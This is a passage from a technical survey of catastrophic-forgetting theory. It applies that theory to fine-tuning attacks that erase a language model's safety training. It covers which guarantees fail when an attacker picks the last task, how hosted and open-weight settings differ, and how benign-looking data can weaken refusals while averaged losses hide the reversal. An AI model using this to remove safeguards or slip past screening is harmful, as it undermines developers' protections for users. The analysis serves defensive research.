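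The second parameter needs the opposite treatment. Task 1 provides little information about it, so its error variance is about n after task 1. Task 2's loss multiplies that variance by 1/n, so the parameter again adds about 1 to the loss unless the model refits it, which requires a penalty well below 1/n. An L2 penalty is equally strong for both parameters, so at least one of the losses stays large as the data grow.

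Li and colleagues call the resulting excess loss on the new task "intransigence". With μ of order 1/√n, forgetting shrinks as 1/n but intransigence does not shrink. With μ of order n^(−1.5), intransigence shrinks but forgetting does not. They also simulated three pairs of tasks in 200 dimensions and tuned the penalty for each. For similar tasks, the penalty did not change how fast the error fell with more data. For less similar tasks, training without a penalty did worse than training on both datasets, and adding the penalty closed the gap. For the least similar pair, training with the penalty also did worse than training on both datasets.

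They conjecture that a penalty that uses the curvature of the old loss to protect some directions more than others could solve the hard example. It could do so without sacrificing either task, because a joint solution exists. For an opposed task, no other penalty can improve on the L2 penalty, which already reaches the best possible trade-offs.

### Choosing a compromise

When tasks conflict, a method needs a goal other than zero forgetting. In *PMF-CL*, Nair, Eryilmaz and Liu (2026) propose looking for a Pareto-optimal model, one that can't be improved on any task without getting worse on another. Many models qualify, including one that solves task 1 perfectly and ignores an opposed task 2. To choose among them, they weight each task's average loss by the task's number of examples and minimize the sum. This gives the same model as training on all the data at once, regardless of task order.

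When two tasks have opposite targets of 1 and −1, the output that minimizes the sum of their losses, weighted by sample size, depends only on the proportions of the data. If task 1 has 900 examples and task 2 has 100, that output is 0.8, with losses of 0.04 on task 1 and 3.24 on task 2. With equal numbers of examples, it is 0. Weighting by sample size is a choice about which task to prioritize, and other weights are equally valid mathematically. It gives an important task with few examples little protection.

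In linear regression, the method achieves this without storing old data. The loss on a task is a quadratic bowl, so its shape and the position of its lowest point describe it completely, apart from a constant. After each task the algorithm keeps only the current best parameters and a matrix A that holds the weighted average curvature of all the bowls so far. When task k arrives, it finds that task's own minimum, θ_k, and solves

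A_k · (change in parameters) = α_k H_k (θ_k − current parameters),

where H_k is the curvature of the new bowl and α_k is the new task's share of all the examples. The accumulated curvature makes the model resist movement in directions that matter to earlier tasks, much as Li and colleagues suggested. Nair and colleagues note that with these weights the calculation is the same as recursive least squares, a method from 1950.

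The matrix has d² entries for d parameters, regardless of the number of tasks. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers. Keeping only an approximate diagonal reduces the memory to about d numbers but loses the exact guarantee.

For other losses, the method replaces each task's loss with a quadratic that lies above it and touches it at its minimum, then finds the best compromise between the quadratics. This gives an upper bound on forgetting, but the bound is loose when the quadratic rises much faster than the true loss. The compromise also may not be Pareto-optimal for the original losses. The method applies to linear classifiers, but Nair and colleagues leave standard deep networks to future work.

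The linear version was tested on ten artificial regression tasks. The teacher took a small random step between tasks. Averaged over ten trials, the linear version had a lower error than plain sequential training, two forms of replay and Synaptic Intelligence, and it was equally accurate on early and late tasks. These tasks conflicted only mildly because the teacher drifted slowly, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods compare on tasks that demand opposite answers.

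### Bounds from distance and from gradients

Two papers from October 2026 bound forgetting without assuming a joint solution or a linear model. *Formalizing Forgetting* uses the distance between the tasks' best parameters. Its main theorem assumes the loss on every example is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Each task then has exactly one set of best parameters, so if these differ between tasks, the tasks conflict to some degree.

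The model makes one pass through each task's n examples. With step size γ and minimum curvature μ, the bound depends on the factor q = 4(1 − γμ)^n, which shrinks as the tasks get longer. If q is below 1, the squared distance between the best settings of tasks i and j, where j comes later, enters the bound with the weight

(q + 2) · q^(T−j).

Each task that follows task j multiplies this weight by q, so the last task has the largest weight. When two tasks have opposite teachers of length 1, training is long and there is no noise, the bound approaches 8, while the true forgetting in this measure is 4.

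These weights are never negative, so a greater distance never lowers the bound. The exact formula for random inputs allows negative weights, and the paper acknowledges that its upper bound can't reproduce cases where less similar tasks cause less forgetting. Its experiments with small networks also test something slightly different from the theorem. They change the inputs by replacing the classes or shuffling the pixels, and no two tasks require opposite answers for the same images.

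Training length had a strong effect. On shuffled handwritten digits, average accuracy on earlier tasks rose by 3 points when each task had 1,500 examples and fell by 16 points when each had 5,000. The theorem allows for this because its noise term grows with the number of examples. Longer training on a new task also means more updates that move the model away from the old ones.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, use the gradients during training instead. A small training step on the new task changes the old task's loss by roughly minus the step size times the inner product of the two tasks' gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, the step helps both tasks. Adding up these inner products, each multiplied by its step size, gives the cumulative gradient alignment G. With a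 constant step size c and N steps on each of m later tasks, the average loss on the old task's training examples rises by at most

−G + ½ β c² L² N m,

where L limits how steep the loss can be and β limits how fast its gradient can change. This part of the analysis needs neither convexity nor a particular architecture. Further terms cover the difference between training examples and new ones, and they shrink as the number of examples grows.

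For the opposed task with one parameter and targets 1 and −1, the two gradients are 2(w − 1) and 2(w + 1), which have opposite signs everywhere between w = 1 and w = −1. With very small steps, G comes to −4 and the second term vanishes, so the bound is 4, exactly the true increase. At the start, however, the inner product is zero because the model is at the minimum of task 1, where that task's gradient is zero. Checking gradient alignment before training on task 2 would therefore reveal no conflict, even though the tasks are opposed.

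The bound is less informative when the steps are large. Zheng and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten tasks from CIFAR-100 and estimated G with samples from the earlier tasks. With a constant learning rate, the estimated alignment was large and positive, especially for the earliest tasks, and it predicted the actual change in loss poorly. The estimate was close to the actual change only when the learning rate decreased with each task.

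Some training methods, such as Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM), enforce gradient alignment directly. GEM stores examples from earlier tasks and adjusts each new gradient so that its inner product with the gradients on those examples is never negative. On the one-parameter opposed task, GEM allows a small first step away from w = 1, because the old gradient is zero there, but blocks every further step toward −1. The model therefore retains task 1 almost fully and barely learns task 2.

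## From linear regression to neural networks

The exact formulas for forgetting come from models whose outputs are linear in their parameters. Neural networks are nonlinear, but a network whose parameters change very little during training behaves almost like a linear model, so most of the linear results apply to it. Fine-tuning a language model doesn't always keep the parameter changes that small, and deep networks can forget in ways that are impossible in linear models.

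### The kernel regime

Let f(x; θ) be a network's output for an input x when its parameters are θ. For a language model, f could be a single score that is positive if the model tends to refuse the request x and negative if it tends to comply. The gradient φ(x) lists how fast this score rises as each parameter increases, starting from the initial parameters θ_0. For a small enough change in the parameters,

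f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + φ(x) · (θ − θ_0).

The right-hand side is a linear model whose inputs are the gradients φ(x) and whose parameters are the changes θ − θ_0. Its kernel is the set of dot products K(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′), which measure how similar two inputs are in terms of these gradients. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "kernel behavior" for training in which the output follows this approximation and the gradients stay nearly the same as before training. Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the kernel of a suitably initialized random network stays fixed during training as the network's width goes to infinity.

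In this regime, gradient descent on the squared error still converges to the nearest solution, so each stage of training is again a projection. The principal angles are now those between the spans of the tasks' gradients, which Doan and colleagues also compare with their overlap matrix. The worst-case bounds for each ordering also hold if the gradients are scaled as the inputs were. But the tasks must be jointly solvable in the linear approximation, which is a stricter condition than joint solvability for the full network.

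### How new training data change old answers

Suppose a model trains on new examples X_2 with the required outputs y_2. Before this stage its outputs are f(X_2), so it has to correct the errors y_2 − f(X_2). If the rows of a matrix Φ_2 are the gradients of the new examples, the smallest parameter change that corrects all the errors is

Δθ = Φ_2ᵀ (Φ_2 Φ_2ᵀ)⁻¹ (y_2 − f(X_2)).

The output on an old prompt x changes by φ(x) · Δθ. Every product of two gradients in this expression is an entry of the kernel, so

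change in f(x) = K(x, X_2) K(X_2, X_2)⁻¹ (y_2 − f(X_2)).

The inverse exists as long as no new example's gradient is a combination of the others.

For example, an old prompt and a new one might have gradients of length 1 and a similarity of 0.8. The model's refusal score starts at 1 on both, and the new data require a score of −1 on the new prompt. Training therefore changes the new prompt's score by −2 and the old prompt's score by 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6, from 1 to −0.6. The model now tends to comply with the old prompt, which was not in the new data. Some setting of the parameters fits both examples, giving 1 on the old prompt and −1 on the new one, but training on the new prompt alone doesn't find it.

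With several new prompts, the inverse matrix accounts for the overlap among them. The table shows the effect on an old prompt that has a similarity of 0.6 to each new prompt, when every new prompt requires a change of −2.

| New prompts | Change on the old prompt |
|---|---|
| One | −1.2 |
| Two, with similarity 0.9 to each other | −1.26 |
| Two, with similarity 0 to each other | −2.4 |

A near-duplicate of the first prompt adds almost nothing because the first prompt already produces most of the change the duplicate requires. The effects of two unrelated prompts add up, and the old score moves further than either new score.

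Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved the formula for any number of tasks in sequence, with or without a penalty on moving the parameters. Without the penalty, the squared distance the parameters move is (y_2 − f(X_2))ᵀ K(X_2, X_2)⁻¹ (y_2 − f(X_2)), which is 4 in the example with one new prompt and a required change of −2. They used this quantity to measure how dissimilar a task is from what the model has already learned, and their bound on test error grows with it. The bound is therefore larger when training alternates between two dissimilar tasks than when it finishes one before starting the other. In most experiments on task order, however, final loss was lower when neighboring tasks were dissimilar.

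The formula also has a version for a single small training step, which does not require the kernel to stay fixed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which is about models that refuse harmless requests, uses this version to study how training on one prompt affects the answer to another. The change in the log-probabilities is the product of the learning rate and three matrices, apart from a small error. The matrices are the loss gradient on the training prompt, the current kernel between the two prompts, and a matrix that converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. The paper applies the formula only to the first token of the answer, because each later token also depends on the ones before it.

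### Orthogonal gradient descent

If training on a new task changes old answers because the two tasks have similar gradients, one can try to remove the shared part. Orthogonal gradient descent, which Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues proposed in 2019, stores the gradients of the model's outputs on old examples. During training on a new task, it subtracts from each update the component that lies in the span of the stored gradients.

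In the kernel regime, this completely protects the stored examples. The total change Δθ is perpendicular to every stored gradient, so φ(x) · Δθ = 0 for a stored example x, and the output on x stays as it was after training on the task x came from. Abbana Bennani and colleagues proved that this holds for any number of later tasks if the memory can hold all the gradients.

In the example with a similarity of 0.8, the method keeps only the part of the new gradient that is perpendicular to the old one, and this part has length 0.6. The model can still reach the required −1 on the new prompt, but its parameters have to move 2/0.6, or about 3.3, instead of 2. The old score stays at 1. As the similarity approaches 1, the distance grows without limit. At exactly 1, the model can't learn the new answer at all, so on an opposed task it keeps all its old outputs and learns nothing new.

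The guarantee doesn't cover old examples outside the memory unless their gradients lie in the span of the stored gradients. Each stored gradient has one entry per trainable parameter, so keeping 1,000 of them for a 7-billion-parameter model means storing 7 trillion numbers. Because of this memory requirement, Abbana Bennani and colleagues had to use small networks on their harder image tasks.

They also tested how much a changing kernel weakens the method. Their variant, OGD+, keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients after every task. The table shows average forgetting in percentage points of accuracy.

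| Benchmark | Parameters per example | Stored gradients | Recomputed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing helped on both digit benchmarks, where the networks were smallest relative to the data, which fits the theory that their gradients had changed. It made no real difference on the other two, where forgetting was still 13 to 22 points. A stable kernel evidently isn't enough to prevent forgetting when forgetting is measured on whole tasks but the guarantee covers only the stored examples.

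### Does fine-tuning stay in the kernel regime?

Malladi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Each task was phrased as a blank to fill in, such as "It was ___" after a film review, with "great" and "terrible" as the possible answers. They counted a task as showing kernel behavior if it passed three tests:

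- A classifier that used only the kernel had to reach at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance.
- The linear approximation had to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.
- The kernel had to change by less than a set amount.

Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently. On film reviews with 16 examples per class, the kernel classifier was 88.3% accurate and the fine-tuned model 89.0%. On sorting questions by type, they were 56.0% and 80.3% accurate. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand, and recovering half of the improvement is a lenient test for predicting how much an old answer will change.

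Their theorem explains why some tasks would pass. It assumes that the task is "natural", meaning that wider pretrained models come closer to solving it without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then has little to correct, so the parameters hardly move. An opposed task is about as far from natural as a task can be, since the starting model gives the wrong answer on every example. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to fine-tuning that reverses a model's safety training, although such fine-tuning could still be nearly linear.

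The optimizer also changes the formula. Early in training, Adam moves each parameter by roughly the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues show that the kernel for this case multiplies one example's gradient by the signs of the other's. This similarity isn't symmetric, so training on prompt A can affect prompt B more than training on B affects A. For LoRA with plain gradient descent, they prove that the kernel is nearly the same as for full fine-tuning if the added matrices have a high enough rank. In the kernel regime, LoRA would then change old answers about as much as full fine-tuning does.

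More recent work asks how to keep fine-tuning close to linear. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained parameters. They prove that the distance moved after training time t is at most

2 · G · (initial error) · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ,

where G limits how fast the outputs can change with the parameters. Without the penalty, the last factor becomes t and the bound grows forever. They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with LoRA. The table gives their results for film reviews, where the gap is the difference in outputs between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation.

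| Penalty λ | Distance moved | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

The strongest penalty cut the gap by about 39% compared with no penalty, but it also lowered accuracy. The gap did not shrink steadily as the penalty grew. The model without a penalty moved furthest, but its gap was smaller than those of the models with weak penalties. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues recommend a penalty strength proportional to the initial error on the new task. An opposed task has a large initial error, so the model would need a strong penalty to stay nearly linear while learning it.

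Predicting which old answers will change most does not require the kernel to stay fixed. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the kernel between pairs of handwritten digits stays relatively stable during training. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found in 2024 that the relative influence of one prompt on others also stays roughly stable when a language model is fine-tuned. If so, the kernel from before fine-tuning could be used to rank old prompts by how exposed their answers are to change, even where it mispredicts the size of the changes.

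### Lazy training and feature learning

The kernel regime is also called lazy training, because the network's internal features hardly change. The opposite is feature learning, where training reshapes them. *The Importance of Being Lazy* controls the amount of feature learning with a setting, γ_0, from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich feature learning). In image classifiers that learned CIFAR-10 as a sequence of tasks, forgetting jumped sharply above a threshold of about γ_0 = 0.1. Final accuracy was best near this threshold, where the network learned enough features to do well on new tasks without losing many old ones. The best γ_0 was the same for narrow and wide networks.

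The paper uses this threshold to explain why researchers disagreed about model size. Some had found that wider networks forget less, and others that this advantage disappears with longer training. Under the usual way of scaling a network, more width reduces feature learning, and forgetting falls. If the scaling instead keeps the amount of feature learning constant, extra width doesn't help. Longer training also increases feature learning, which could cancel the benefit of width.

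For two tasks, the paper also derives how forgetting changes at each moment of training on the second. Let e_1 and e_2 be the remaining errors (required output minus actual output) on an example from each task. With forgetting defined as the rise in half the squared error on task 1, its rate of change is

−Σ e_1 · K(x_1, x_2) · e_2,

summed over all pairs of examples. This equation holds with or without feature learning, as long as K is the kernel at that moment. In the refusal example, the old score soon falls below its target of 1, so e_1 is positive, while e_2 is negative because the new score still has to fall. With a positive kernel, forgetting increases. Feature learning makes this hard to predict because K itself changes along the way.

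More feature learning doesn't always mean more forgetting. When each task had many classes, so that the tasks had more in common, networks with a high γ_0 sometimes forgot less than those with a moderate one. The paper calls this a "pretraining effect", in which the network learns features from the first task that it can reuse on later ones, so it becomes effectively lazy afterwards. A pretrained language model might behave the same way on a task that resembles its earlier training.

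Lazy training doesn't protect a model from an opposed task, though, because any model that fits the opposed task reverses its old answers. The lazy networks that forgot little in these experiments were trained on tasks with different images.

### Deep networks that never reach a joint solution

For linear models, alternating between two jointly solvable tasks eventually solves both. Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, prove that this can fail in a nonlinear model with only four parameters. They study homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. With a very weak penalty on moving the parameters, training on a task takes such a network to the nearest point that solves the task, as in the linear case.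 But the solutions no longer form a flat surface, and they can form several separate pieces.

The counterexample is a model with two inputs and the output

(u_1² − v_1²) x_1 + (u_2² − v_2²) x_2.

Each task has one example, and the output has to be at least 1. The inputs are almost exactly (1/9, 1) for task 1 and (1/9, −1) for task 2. Setting u_1 to about 3 and the other parameters to 0 would solve both tasks. But the nearest solution to task 1 from zero has u_2 = 1, because the second input is nine times larger and needs a much smaller parameter. Task 2 requires the opposite sign on that input. The smallest correction again changes only u_2 and v_2, to about 0.5 and 1.12, which drops the output on task 1 to about −1.

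Every later stage repeats this reversal, while u_1 and v_1 stay at zero. A linear model with the same inputs would get about 2.4% closer to its joint solution at each stage. The failure occurs for a range of inputs and any task ordering, and similar constructions produce it from random starting points. Two tasks that one model could satisfy can therefore behave like conflicting tasks during training.

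Schliserman and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the outputs change smoothly with the parameters and the model starts close enough to a joint solution, it converges to one at an exponential rate. For M tasks in random order, the expected distance to the nearest joint solution after k stages shrinks at least by the factor

exp(−(k/M) · r² / (4G² ‖θ*‖²)),

where r is the power of c (equal to the number of layers in a simple network), θ* is a nearby joint solution and G limits how fast the output can change. If r is a tenth of G‖θ*‖, the guarantee for two tasks takes about 550 stages to halve the distance. Extra layers usually weaken it, because G tends to grow exponentially with depth and r only linearly. Schliserman and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may start near a joint solution, since they often do fairly well on new tasks without fine-tuning. An opposed task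 has no joint solution to start near.

### Why ordinary training damages sensitive directions

Training a deep network on a second task can harm its performance on the first far more than a random parameter change of the same size, even when the two tasks are unrelated. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, relate this to curvature, which is how fast the old task's loss rises as the parameters move away from its minimum. The loss is almost flat in most directions and rises steeply in a few.

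The Hessian matrix H describes these curvatures. Its eigenvectors are the directions and its eigenvalues the curvatures along them, which add up to the trace, tr H. For a model with p parameters and an update Δθ, Peng and colleagues measure "adversarial alignment" as

α = p · (Δθᵀ H Δθ) / (tr H · ‖Δθ‖²).

The ratio α is the curvature along the update divided by the average curvature over all directions. A random update has an α of about 1. For example, if a model has 1,000 parameters, with curvature 10 in ten directions and 0 in the rest, the average curvature is 0.1. If 10% of an update's squared length lies in those ten directions, the curvature along the update is 1 and α is 10.

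At a minimum of the old loss the slope is zero, so for a small update forgetting is approximately ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ. Rewriting this in terms of α gives

forgetting ≈ ½ · α · ‖Δθ‖² · (tr H / p).

Forgetting thus depends on how closely the update aligns with the sharp directions, how large the update is, and how sensitive the old task is to random changes.

Peng and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on the first two of ten tasks from CIFAR-100. In another test, two of these networks learned to classify images and then to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Nearly 10% of the update lay in the sharpest 0.06% of directions, about 170 times the share for a random update. Random updates of the same size caused almost no forgetting. Alignment was on the order of 1,000 and stayed high over the first 80 steps. The formula matched actual forgetting best at the start of training. Later, higher-order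 effects that the formula leaves out also contributed to forgetting.

It's surprising that training on a film review would push a network toward the few directions that matter for recognizing images. Peng and colleagues argue that the information about these directions must come from the weights, because the network carries over nothing else from the old task. They explain the mechanism with deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row.

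A two-layer linear network outputs W_2 W_1 x, so a change in W_1 can affect the output only through W_2. Suppose that after the old task, W_2 passes on ten directions and almost blocks the others. Then the old loss is sensitive only to changes in W_1 that go through those ten directions. The new task's gradient also reaches W_1 through W_2, so it lies in the same ten directions, whatever the new data are. A one-layer network has no second matrix to restrict the gradient in this way.

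The blocking arises because training with a small penalty on large weights leaves each matrix close to low rank, meaning that only a few directions pass through it strongly. Peng and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the first step of training on the new task,

α ≳ p / (2d · R),

where d is the input size and R is a soft count of the directions that matter after old-task training. For images of 784 pixels and ten equally strong directions, the bound is 0.5 for one layer, 78 for two and 118 for three. In their experiments too, alignment didn't depend on the rank of the old task with one layer, and was inversely proportional to it with two or more.

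The sharp change from one layer to two is partly due to the setup. The old inputs are rescaled to vary equally in every direction, so a one-layer model has the same curvature in every direction and an α of exactly 1. With ordinary images, even one layer has sharp directions, and a second task with similar images would align with them. The theory also covers only the first training step, and the new task is a random rotation of the old one rather than a task chosen to do harm. Peng and colleagues leave the theory for nonlinear networks as an open question, although their experiments include such networks.

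### Protecting both sides of each layer

Several existing gradient projection methods remove the part of each layer's update that acts on the old task's inputs to that layer. In the experiments, these methods reduced alignment from about 1,000 to about 100. They don't work for the first layer, where no earlier matrix has filtered the inputs and the alignment comes from the later layers. Peng and colleagues therefore add a second projection, backGP, which removes the part of the update along the old task's main gradients at the layer's output. If G is a layer's gradient, the update becomes B G F, where F is the input-side projection and B is the output-side projection.

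The table shows results from adding backGP to one of these methods, NSCL, which already included a regularizer that helps the network learn new tasks. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Forgetting without backGP | With backGP | Final accuracy without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 8.4 | 1.4 | 82.0% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 10.7 | 0.9 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
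| TinyImageNet, 25 tasks | 9.1 | 0.9 | 68.8% | 73.2% |

Accuracy on each task right after learning it fell by about 2 to 3 points, so the protection makes the network somewhat worse at learning. Peng and colleagues report an average of 10.8 points less forgetting and 12.7 points higher accuracy than with earlier projection methods, but those figures include the effect of the regularizer. The second projection alone reduced forgetting by 8.1 points and raised accuracy by 5.9. Every task had its own output layer, so these tests don't show how backGP handles tasks that require opposite answers from the same output.

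### The most damaging update of a given size

The alignment measure has a ceiling. The curvature along any update is at most the largest curvature, λ_max, so Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ λ_max ‖Δθ‖². Putting this into the definition gives

α ≤ p · λ_max / tr H,

which is the number of parameters times the largest curvature, divided by the total curvature. An update reaches the ceiling if it lies entirely along the sharpest direction. In the example with 1,000 parameters and ten sharp directions, the ceiling is 100, ten times the alignment of the update described there.

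Someone who could choose the update directly would pick the sharpest direction. In the networks Peng and colleagues tested, ordinary training put only about a tenth of the update in the sharpest 0.06% of directions. If the loss is nearly flat elsewhere, an update of the same length along the sharpest direction would cause at least ten times as much forgetting. Forgetting is at most ½ λ_max ‖Δθ‖², where λ_max is the largest curvature, as long as the update is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model is no safer from a chosen update of the same length unless its largest curvature is smaller.

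For the same reason, α isn't comparable between models of different sizes. Suppose a linear model has one old example, whose input has length 1 and whose correct output is 1. All the curvature lies along that input, so the ceiling on α is the number of parameters. Training on the opposed task moves the model a distance of 2 in that direction. α is then 10 for a model with ten parameters and a million for a model with a million, but the loss on the old task is 4 in both cases.

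An update with a low α can also reverse every old answer. Suppose the old task has inputs (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and the correct output for both is 1, so the model has learned the parameters (1, 10). The opposed task moves them to (−1, −10). This update reaches only 2% of the ceiling because nearly all of its length lies in the flatter direction. It still flips both outputs because it is large, with a squared length of 404. A limit on alignment therefore can't rule out complete forgetting unless something also limits how far the parameters move.

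## Which assumptions fail when an attacker chooses the last task

Evron and colleagues proved that a model which trains once on each of many tasks can forget almost everything about the earlier ones. Safety training is an early task and fine-tuning adds later ones, so an attacker who chooses the fine-tuning data could choose tasks that erase the safety training. The theorem does not prove that an attacker can always do this.

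The theorem assumes that one parameter vector can solve every task, and that training on each task runs to convergence using plain gradient descent, with no protection for earlier tasks. Near-total forgetting also requires many tasks, in an order the opponent picks. The results in which forgetting shrinks to zero require a cyclic or random order.

A guarantee covers only tasks that meet its conditions, so it doesn't apply if the attacker chooses a task that violates one of them. Dropping an assumption gives the attacker more tasks to choose from, which can make the worst case worse but not better.

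The theorem also lets the opponent design every task, including the first, but an attacker inherits the first task from the developer. Suppose the shortest solution to task 1 has length a. The 2022 scaling limits the joint solution w* to length 1, so after task 1 the squared distance to w* is at most 1 − a². No sequence of jointly solvable tasks can then raise the loss on task 1 above this limit, which is 0.36 for a = 0.8. Near-total forgetting therefore requires a first task that the model almost solved before any training, which doesn't describe safety training well. But the scaling is only a convention for comparing losses. An attacker doesn't have to follow it, and a longer joint solution raises the limit.

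### Hosted fine-tuning and published weights

In a hosted service, the customer uploads examples, and the provider trains and runs the model on its own servers. Alssum and colleagues assume that the provider controls the safety training and the fine-tuning procedure but not the uploaded data. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer specifies a base model, a training file and a training method, and the file needs only ten examples.

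The provider can still reject the data. Microsoft screens training files and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It also tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. For one type of deployment, Microsoft does not let customers download the fine-tuned model. A provider that keeps the weights also controls the last training stage, because it can add another.

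OpenAI is phasing out some of this access. Its *Deprecations* page shows that since May 7, 2026, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model on its self-serve platform can't start. Active existing customers can create new fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them controls the data, the procedure and the last training stage. Alssum and colleagues group defenses by whether they act before, during or after fine-tuning. An attacker with the weights can skip defenses that act during or after fine-tuning, so the developer has to rely on those applied before release. One of these, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during the developer's own training and tries to counteract its effects.

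The table shows how each assumption fares in the two settings.

| Assumption | Hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| One model can solve every task | Fails if contradictory examples get past screening | Fails whenever the attacker chooses |
| Cyclic or random order | Holds only if the provider keeps returning to safety training | Attacker has no reason to return to safety training |
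| Many tasks | Customer may be able to run one job after another | No limit on the number, but one can be enough |
| Training to convergence | Provider can limit the number of steps | Attacker can train for as long as compute allows |
| Plain gradient descent | Provider can use methods that protect safety | Attacker can use any method |

### Compatible, contradictory and mixed data

Whether one model can satisfy both tasks depends on the fine-tuning data. Arithmetic problems are compatible with safe behavior, because a model can solve them and still refuse harmful requests. Harmful requests paired with compliant answers are incompatible with safe behavior. Some datasets mix the two, as in one of Alssum and colleagues' tests, where the customer's 5,000 examples were 90% arithmetic problems and 10% harmful requests with harmful answers.

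The theorems for jointly solvable tasks apply only if a single model can fit all the data, so they don't apply to a mixture that is 90% compatible. If no model can both fit the 500 harmful examples and refuse such requests, the assumption fails for the whole dataset. Alssum and colleagues also distinguish conflict from forgetting, and say that poisoned data bring both. Screening can restore the assumption only if it removes every contradictory example.

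The distinction is hard to apply to these tests. The safety data included 5,000 harmful prompts from one public collection, and the harmful fine-tuning examples came from another. If no prompt is in both, a large enough network could memorize which ones to refuse and which to answer, so the two training sets would, strictly speaking, be jointly solvable. But the harmful examples contradict the rule the developer wanted the model to learn, which is to refuse all such requests.

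The theorems offer little protection whether a task is defined as a general rule or only as a list of training prompts. If it is a general rule, no single solution satisfies both the safety task and the attacker's task, so the assumption that a joint solution exists fails. If it is only a list of prompts, a joint solution may exist, but the bounds grow with its squared norm, which can be very large when nearly identical prompts require opposite answers.

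Compatible data can also do damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several families of language model on harmless data and found that examples with large gradients hurt safety much more than others, pushing the models back toward their behavior before safety training. Filtering out these examples preserved more of the safe behavior while keeping performance on the new tasks competitive.

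An attacker can also write examples that look compatible with safety training. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, described an experiment that used training examples designed to make the model more responsive to users in general. The examples were not explicitly harmful and moderation tools did not flag them, but training on 10 to 100 of them was enough to weaken the model's refusals. None of the examples had to contradict a particular refusal, so a provider that checks them one at a time could miss the problem.

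### The conflict in terms of probabilities

When two regression tasks require opposite outputs for the same inputs, their combined loss can't fall below a fixed positive value. A corresponding argument applies to language models, which produce probabilities over responses.

Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to comply with a certain harmful prompt with probability 1 − e. A response can't both comply and refuse, so all possible refusals together have a probability of at most e. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired response. The refusal loss on this prompt is therefore at least

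ln(1/e).

This is 4.6 for e = 0.01 and 6.9 for e = 0.001. A model that refuses 99% of the time has a loss of only 0.01, if any wording counts as a refusal. The loss on one particular wording is higher, since that wording has only part of the total probability.

The same arithmetic limits the attacker. If a provider keeps the refusal loss on a prompt at or below 0.1, the model refuses it with probability at least 0.905. It then complies with probability at most 0.095, so the loss on the attacker's example is at least 2.35, and no training method can make both losses small.

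This argument does not depend on the order of the tasks, the size of the model or the optimizer. It gives a lower bound on the refusal loss if the model learns to comply, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning will succeed. The bound applies to each prompt separately, so if the attacker's data cover a tenth of the safety prompts and e is 0.01, the average refusal loss on the safety data is at least 0.46. How the model treats the other prompts depends on how far the new behavior spreads.

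A reversal can be easy to overlook in training logs, which often give the average loss per token (a word or part of a word). For a refusal of 20 tokens, a total loss of 4.6 is only 0.23 per token, even though the model now refuses at most one time in a hundred.

### Order and number of tasks

Guarantees for cyclic orderings assume that the model returns to each task. Guarantees for random orderings assume that the adversary chooses the tasks before the order is drawn at random. An attack on safety training meets neither condition, because the attacker's data always come after the safety data, and training ends without returning to them.

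A customer of a hosted service may be able to build a longer sequence by running several jobs in a chosen order, since OpenAI's guide allows a job to start from a model that an earlier job produced. In a single pass like this, compatible tasks can cause near-total forgetting. The provider could interrupt the sequence with more safety training, but if the customer's data oppose the safety data, this helps only until the next job, because the loss on the safety task returns to its maximum whenever the model fits the customer's data.

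The theorem requires many tasks because each compatible task can do only limited damage. In the 2022 scaling, one such task can raise the loss on task 1 to at most 1/4. An attacker with contradictory data needs only one stage. The effect appears even in very small simulated networks of adjustable resistors, where *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) found the most forgetting when the second task reversed which of two inputs should give the larger output.

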